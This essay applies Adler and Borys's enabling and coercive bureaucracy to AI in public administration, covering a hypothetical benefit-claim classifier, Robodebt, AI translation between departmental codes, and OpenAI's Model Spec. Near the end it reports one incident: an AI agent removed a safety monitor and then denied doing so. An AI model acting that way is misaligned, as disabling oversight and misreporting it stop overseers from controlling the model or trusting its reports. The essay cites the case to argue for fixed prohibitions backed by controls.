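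Gouldner thought the type depended on whether the two sides' interests conflicted. Adler and Borys reply that a rule can itself create the conflict. If engineers take a standard time from a handbook and managers use it to catch slow workers, managers and workers will fight about speed. They have less to fight about if the workers studied the job and wrote the method themselves.

Design can't remove every conflict, though. Adler and Borys accept that enabling rules aren't possible when an organisation's goals diverge from its employees'. A system meant to help can also be misused. One company built a tracking system to make design changes easier to follow, but within months some managers were using it to pressure their engineers and embarrass rival departments. A senior manager had to insist that procedures be "used as tools, not weapons".

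In *Latitude or Latent Control?* (2018), Beth Bechky and Daisy Chung compared film sets with a maker of semiconductor equipment, where people also had to deal with unexpected problems. On film sets, each craft controlled its own work, which gave crew members the latitude to rearrange things as they went. At the equipment maker, the company's formal controls dominated and the occupations' control was only latent, so people found it harder to improvise together. Film crews also differ from manufacturers in other ways, such as coming together for a single production and depending on reputation for their next job. But the comparison shows that people can share a code and still be flexible. Crew members can improvise partly because everyone knows what a camera operator or an electrician is responsible for.

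Adler later questioned his own division between enabling and coercive bureaucracy. In *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* (2012), he argued that workers usually experience bureaucracy as both at once. Drawing on Karl Marx, he traced this to the capitalist firm, which has to organise cooperation and make a profit from it. A method that workers write down can spare them awkward movements and also let the company run the line faster. If Adler is right, sorting whole institutions into two types is misleading, and it is more useful to examine how each feature of a rule affects each group of people.

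### An AI system that sorts claims

Adler and Borys wrote about employees, but their four features can also apply to people who depend on an office. Suppose benefit claimants describe their circumstances in their own words, and an AI system fits each account to the official categories. One woman writes that she looked after her brother's children while he was in hospital and he gave her $600 for food and petrol. The system classifies the money as casual earnings, which would reduce her benefit, although it might also be a gift or a repayment of expenses. The table shows two ways to build the system.

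| | Enabling version | Coercive version |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | She sees the category before anyone decides, and can correct the account. Her payments continue meanwhile. | She finds out when her payment falls, and has to prove that the money wasn't wages. |
| Internal transparency | The screen shows which of her words the system relied on, the rule, and the effect on her payment. | The screen shows a code and an amount. |
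| Global transparency | She can see who decides next and which other agencies will receive the category. | The category goes to the tax and housing offices without her knowledge. |
| Flexibility | The officer can choose another category, or record that none fits and say why. | The officer can only confirm the system's choice. |

Both versions could use the same AI model and the same categories. In the enabling version, cases that fit no category would also show the office where its categories need work, much as departures from the written method did at NUMMI. Officers and claimants could then draft a new category together, perhaps with an AI mediator like the Habermas Machine.

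This design is untested, and it has a problem that NUMMI's instructions didn't have. Claimants gain money from some categories and lose it from others, so a screen that explains the effect of each also shows a dishonest person what to write. The office could let claimants correct the facts and leave the choice of category to an officer, but a dishonest claimant could still invent facts. And if managers judge officers by how many cases they close, the officers will tend to confirm the system's proposals, even if the screen lets them disagree.

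Repair also takes staff time. Suppose the office handles 100,000 claims a month, 5 percent of claimants make a correction, and an officer needs 20 minutes for each. That comes to about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly 12 full-time officers. Fewer wrong decisions may easily justify these posts, but a government that automates to save on staff will be tempted to cut them.

### Robodebt

Australia's government ran something close to the coercive version from 2015 to 2019, using simple arithmetic instead of AI. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. Murphy (2021) explains how it worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims. Recipients had reported their income every fortnight. The system took the tax office's income figure for a longer period, averaged it across the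 fortnights, and compared the result with what recipients had reported. Unless recipients supplied other information, it treated a difference as evidence of overpayment.

Deanna Amato, who brought a test case in 2019, had worked full time for six months, then stopped to study, and only then claimed a student benefit. Someone like her might earn $26,000 over 13 fortnights of work, then nothing over 13 fortnights on a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $300. With no income while on it, she is entitled to the full amount. But averaging her income over the year makes it $1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have been entitled to only $150 a fortnight and to owe 13 × $350 = $4,550. Robodebt could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing her debt to $5,005.

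Few recipients had the steady income that averaging assumes. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the public inquiry, reports in an article republished by Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The highest share for any type of payment was about 10 percent.

That inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a system that failed on all four of Adler and Borys's features. To repair an error, recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. People who confirmed their yearly earnings online were not warned that the system would average the figure and use it to raise a debt. Officials left the compliance division's phone number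 off the letters to force people to respond online. Nobody had tested the screens on users. On flexibility, iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's finding that the system was "extremely rigid" and could not go beyond its coded rules until somebody changed them.

Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the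 package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Before Robodebt, the department had matched the same kinds of records for years, but officers reviewed only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. They sometimes used averages too, often after the recipient had agreed that the figure was accurate, so people could correct a bad average before it became a debt. Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the predicted savings depended on removing most of the human work, which was also the work that caught errors.

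The scheme would have been unlawful even with better screens, because it averaged people's income and the law based benefits on what they actually earned each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change. Murphy, writing in 2021, saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the system was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. But the Commission, after hearing 115 witnesses, found "dishonesty and collusion" in hiding the scheme's lack of a legal basis. This supports Adler and Borys's point that enabling rules require compatible goals, since a department that treats recipients mainly as a source of savings has little reason to help them prove it wrong.

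The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which match the four features. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments explain in plain language how their systems work and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that a public body have the power to audit these systems, and that managers consult frontline staff and respond to their feedback. These recommendations address failures the Commission documented, but it is untested whether they would prevent another Robodebt. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government responded that it was committed to a legal framework for automated decisions. It had also agreed to draft a right to request "meaningful information" about how these decisions are made.

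### One standard or a translator

Robodebt also failed to translate between two ways of recording income. The tax office recorded it for a year or a period of employment, while the benefits office needed it by the fortnight. Adding up 26 fortnights gives a yearly total, but nobody can work out the fortnightly amounts from the total alone. A better translator would not have solved this, and an AI system given only the tax record would have had to request more information or guess.

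A common standard can prevent such a problem. If employers report wages every payday, both offices can use the same records. But a standard has a drawback when offices have different needs. In the example of the two departments, even the best common code raised the average search cost of a message from 1.6 to 2.0. The departments could instead keep their own codes and translate only the messages that pass between them.

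Let *q* be the share of messages that cross from one department to the other, and *t* the extra effort of translating one of them. With separate codes, the average effort per message is 1.6 + *qt*, which is less than the 2.0 for a shared code when *qt* is below 0.4. If a quarter of messages cross, separate codes take less effort when *t* is below 1.6. If *t* is below 0.4, they take less effort even if every message crosses.

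Cheap AI translation therefore weakens the case for imposing one vocabulary on everybody. A German office could keep categories that capture local nuances while headquarters reads its reports in different ones. But *t* must include the cost of mistakes. Suppose an AI translator costs 0.2 per message and gets 2 percent of messages wrong, and that an unnoticed error eventually costs 100. Errors then add an average of 0.02 × 100 = 2 to the cost of each translated message. Suppose also that a check costing 0.5 per message would catch errors early enough to reduce the cost of each error from 100 to 10. The table compares the options when a quarter of messages cross.

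| | Cost of translating a message (*t*) | Average cost of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| One common code | – | 2.00 |
| Human translator | 3.0 | 2.35 |
| AI translator that makes no errors | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| AI translator, errors go unnoticed | 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 | 2.15 |
| AI translator, with a check | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9 | 1.83 |

In this example the check costs more than twice as much as the translation, but without the check the departments would be better off with a common code. A manager who looked only at the cost of translation would leave the check out.

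People who can check the translations may also become harder to find. Readers can't tell from a fluent translation that a word has changed meaning, as "aircraft" did between the Air Force and the Army. Someone who knows both codes could notice, but fewer people have a reason to learn both when software does the translating.

One alternative is to translate the result back into the sender's own terms and ask whether it is right. Amato didn't need to understand the tax system to answer "Did you earn $1,000 a fortnight while you were studying?" This works only if the question states the claim the office will act on. Robodebt asked people to confirm the yearly figure, which was often correct, and then acted on a fortnightly figure it hadn't shown them. Back-translation would also miss a mistake that the software makes when translating the sender's words and reverses when translating them back.

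Organisations such as Microsoft have tried common standards. The alternative, in which offices keep their own codes and use AI to translate between them, with checks, is untested. It would probably work better for some kinds of information than for others. Two agencies that exchange payment dates thousands of times a day should agree on a single format, but they can still keep their own ways of describing a family's circumstances.

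### Rules for the AI itself

An AI system in an institution also has its own rules to follow. OpenAI calls its public rules the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of the rules about style. Most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

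OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The officials Merton describes had the same problem with the pilot Bernt Balchen, because the people who wrote the residence rule hadn't considered Antarctica.

The move towards judgment is limited. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged. It still classes the document as a set of principles and rules of action. Under that order of authority, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

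Several of the Spec's provisions resemble features of enabling rules. Defaults that people can change give them flexibility. The model must make its actions easy to understand, report disagreements and accept correction, which helps people notice and repair its mistakes. The Spec also limits how far the model may go in working out what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but may not treat its prediction as the user's decision. Weber similarly expected an official who disagreed with an order to voice the objection but not override the order.

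Judgment makes decisions harder to predict. Take again the welfare office with a fixed income line, and suppose that 100 families are just above the line and ten of them can't afford enough food. Under a strict rule, the office refuses all 100, including those ten. An AI system allowed to make exceptions might recognise eight of the ten and wrongly admit four of the other 90, making six mistakes instead of ten. But under the rule, every family would know the answer in advance and could look for help elsewhere. With the AI system, no family would know in advance, and the two hungry families it refused couldn't show that it had broken a rule.

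Using the same AI system in every office could make a family's result depend less on which clerk they saw. But a mistake in the system's judgment would then recur in all of them, and an update could change the results while the written rules stayed the same.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin adds that a week before the revision, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An institution doesn't need a model to decide whether to remove a monitor, so a fixed prohibition seems better there, backed by controls that work even if the model disobeys. Judgment is more useful where cases vary a great deal and people can easily reverse a bad decision, as with the $600 from the claimant's brother if her payments continue during the review.

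Courts make their rulings more predictable by publishing their reasons and following precedent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme similarly recommended that Australia's review tribunal publish social security decisions that involve significant points of law. The Model Spec includes worked examples, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

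A benefits office could publish anonymised versions of its AI system's hardest decisions, with the reasons. To test whether the decisions are predictable, it could give welfare advisers 50 of these cases to study and ask them to predict the outcomes of the next 50. If the advisers did little better than chance, claimants could not realistically plan around the system, and the office would have grounds to return some of those decisions to a fixed rule. This proposal is untested, but an office could try it before the system decided any real claims.
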